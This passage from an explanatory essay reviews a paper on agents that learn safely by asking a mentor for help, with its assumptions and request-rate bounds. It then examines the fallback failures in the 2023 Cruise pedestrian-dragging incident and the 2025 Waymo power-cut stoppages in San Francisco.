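*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) first shows why an agent needs outside help. In its example, an agent must choose between two doors it knows nothing about. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, with no way back. The agent can't learn which is which by trying them, since its first choice is final. Most learning theory avoids this case by assuming that the agent can recover from any error.

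In this model, the agent may ask a mentor at any step and see what the mentor would do before it acts. The agent first works out which action it would choose on its own, then finds the most similar past state in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If the current state is farther than a threshold $\varepsilon$ from that past state, the agent asks and copies the mentor. Otherwise it acts alone. It also asks at random from time to time to keep improving its own choices.

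The proof rests on several assumptions:

- What the mentor does in one state is nearly as good in similar states, and the possible loss grows at most in proportion to the distance between them.
- The agent observes the full state and can measure these distances exactly.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is not too complex, and the states meet a technical condition on how they arise.

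If a state consists of $n$ numbers and the run has $T$ steps, both the number of requests and the total reward lost compared with the mentor grow no faster than roughly

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

Because the exponent is below 1, the share of steps with a request and the average loss per step both shrink towards zero as runs get longer. The added risk of catastrophe over the whole run, compared with the mentor's, also shrinks towards zero. This is possible because the algorithm uses a smaller threshold for longer runs, which makes it more cautious from the start.

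But the share shrinks very slowly when $n$ is large. These figures follow from the formula if one ignores its constants:

| Numbers in a state ($n$) | Share of steps with a request in a run of a million | Steps needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

The formula is an upper limit, and real tasks may need far fewer requests. Still, Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They liken its exact distances to a perfect detector of off-distribution states, which nobody has. Their agent begins with no knowledge and learns only by asking, so starting with recorded data could reduce requests considerably.

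Like the bounds on imitation, the guarantee only compares the agent with its mentor. The proof also assumes that the mentor answers before anything in the environment changes. A car on the road has to keep acting while it waits for an answer.

### A robotaxi that pulled over with a person underneath

Filters, monitors and requests for help all need a fallback, and for a car the obvious ones are stopping and pulling over. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7 miles per hour. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month.

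Cruise's recall report to the US road safety regulator, filed in November 2023, explains the second movement. The collision detection software had classified the impact as a side collision. It was designed to move the car out of traffic after such a collision, so the car pulled over instead of staying where it was. An engineering analysis by Exponent, published with a law firm's report for Cruise in January 2024, found that a side camera had the woman's legs in view. The software detected them briefly but neither classified nor tracked them. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay still after a collision of this kind.

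Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a scrape with another car, because a stationary vehicle in a traffic lane can cause a second crash. But if a person is under the car, pulling over does more harm than staying put. The right choice depends on facts that the collision may have hidden from the sensors. A safety filter that forbade any movement with a person underneath would not have helped here, because the system's estimate of the situation did not include the person.

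The case provides much less evidence about learned policies. The car's perception failed in a rare situation, which is the kind of off-distribution error that learned systems make. But the reports describe a fixed response to a wrong classification, and they do not show that a learned driving policy chose to pull over. The same response would have been harmful after a wrong classification whether the classifier was learned or hand-written.

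### Robotaxis that waited for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets. Waymo explained why in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote employee to confirm that they should proceed. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service.

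By Waymo's own count, its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day. This suggests that the driving system could usually handle such a junction, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of cars that got stuck. The halts are better evidence about the fallback. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

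Such a rule can break down suddenly. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every 100 minutes, and each answer takes an employee one minute. This keeps ten employees busy on average, so a staff of 20 is plenty. If a power cut makes each moving car ask every ten minutes, the 20 employees can keep only about 200 cars moving, while the other 800 stand and wait. The theorem on asking for help limits how many requests one agent makes over a long run, but it does not cover a thousand agents that meet the same unfamiliar situation at the same time.

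Waiting also goes from safe to harmful as more cars do it. One taxi that pauses at a quiet junction delays its passenger by a minute, but dozens can block the streets that fire engines need. Testing each car's decision separately would not reveal the problem, because the harm depends on what the rest of the fleet is doing. To address this, Waymo gave its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. That reduces the number of requests but leaves more decisions at dark junctions to the driving system alone.
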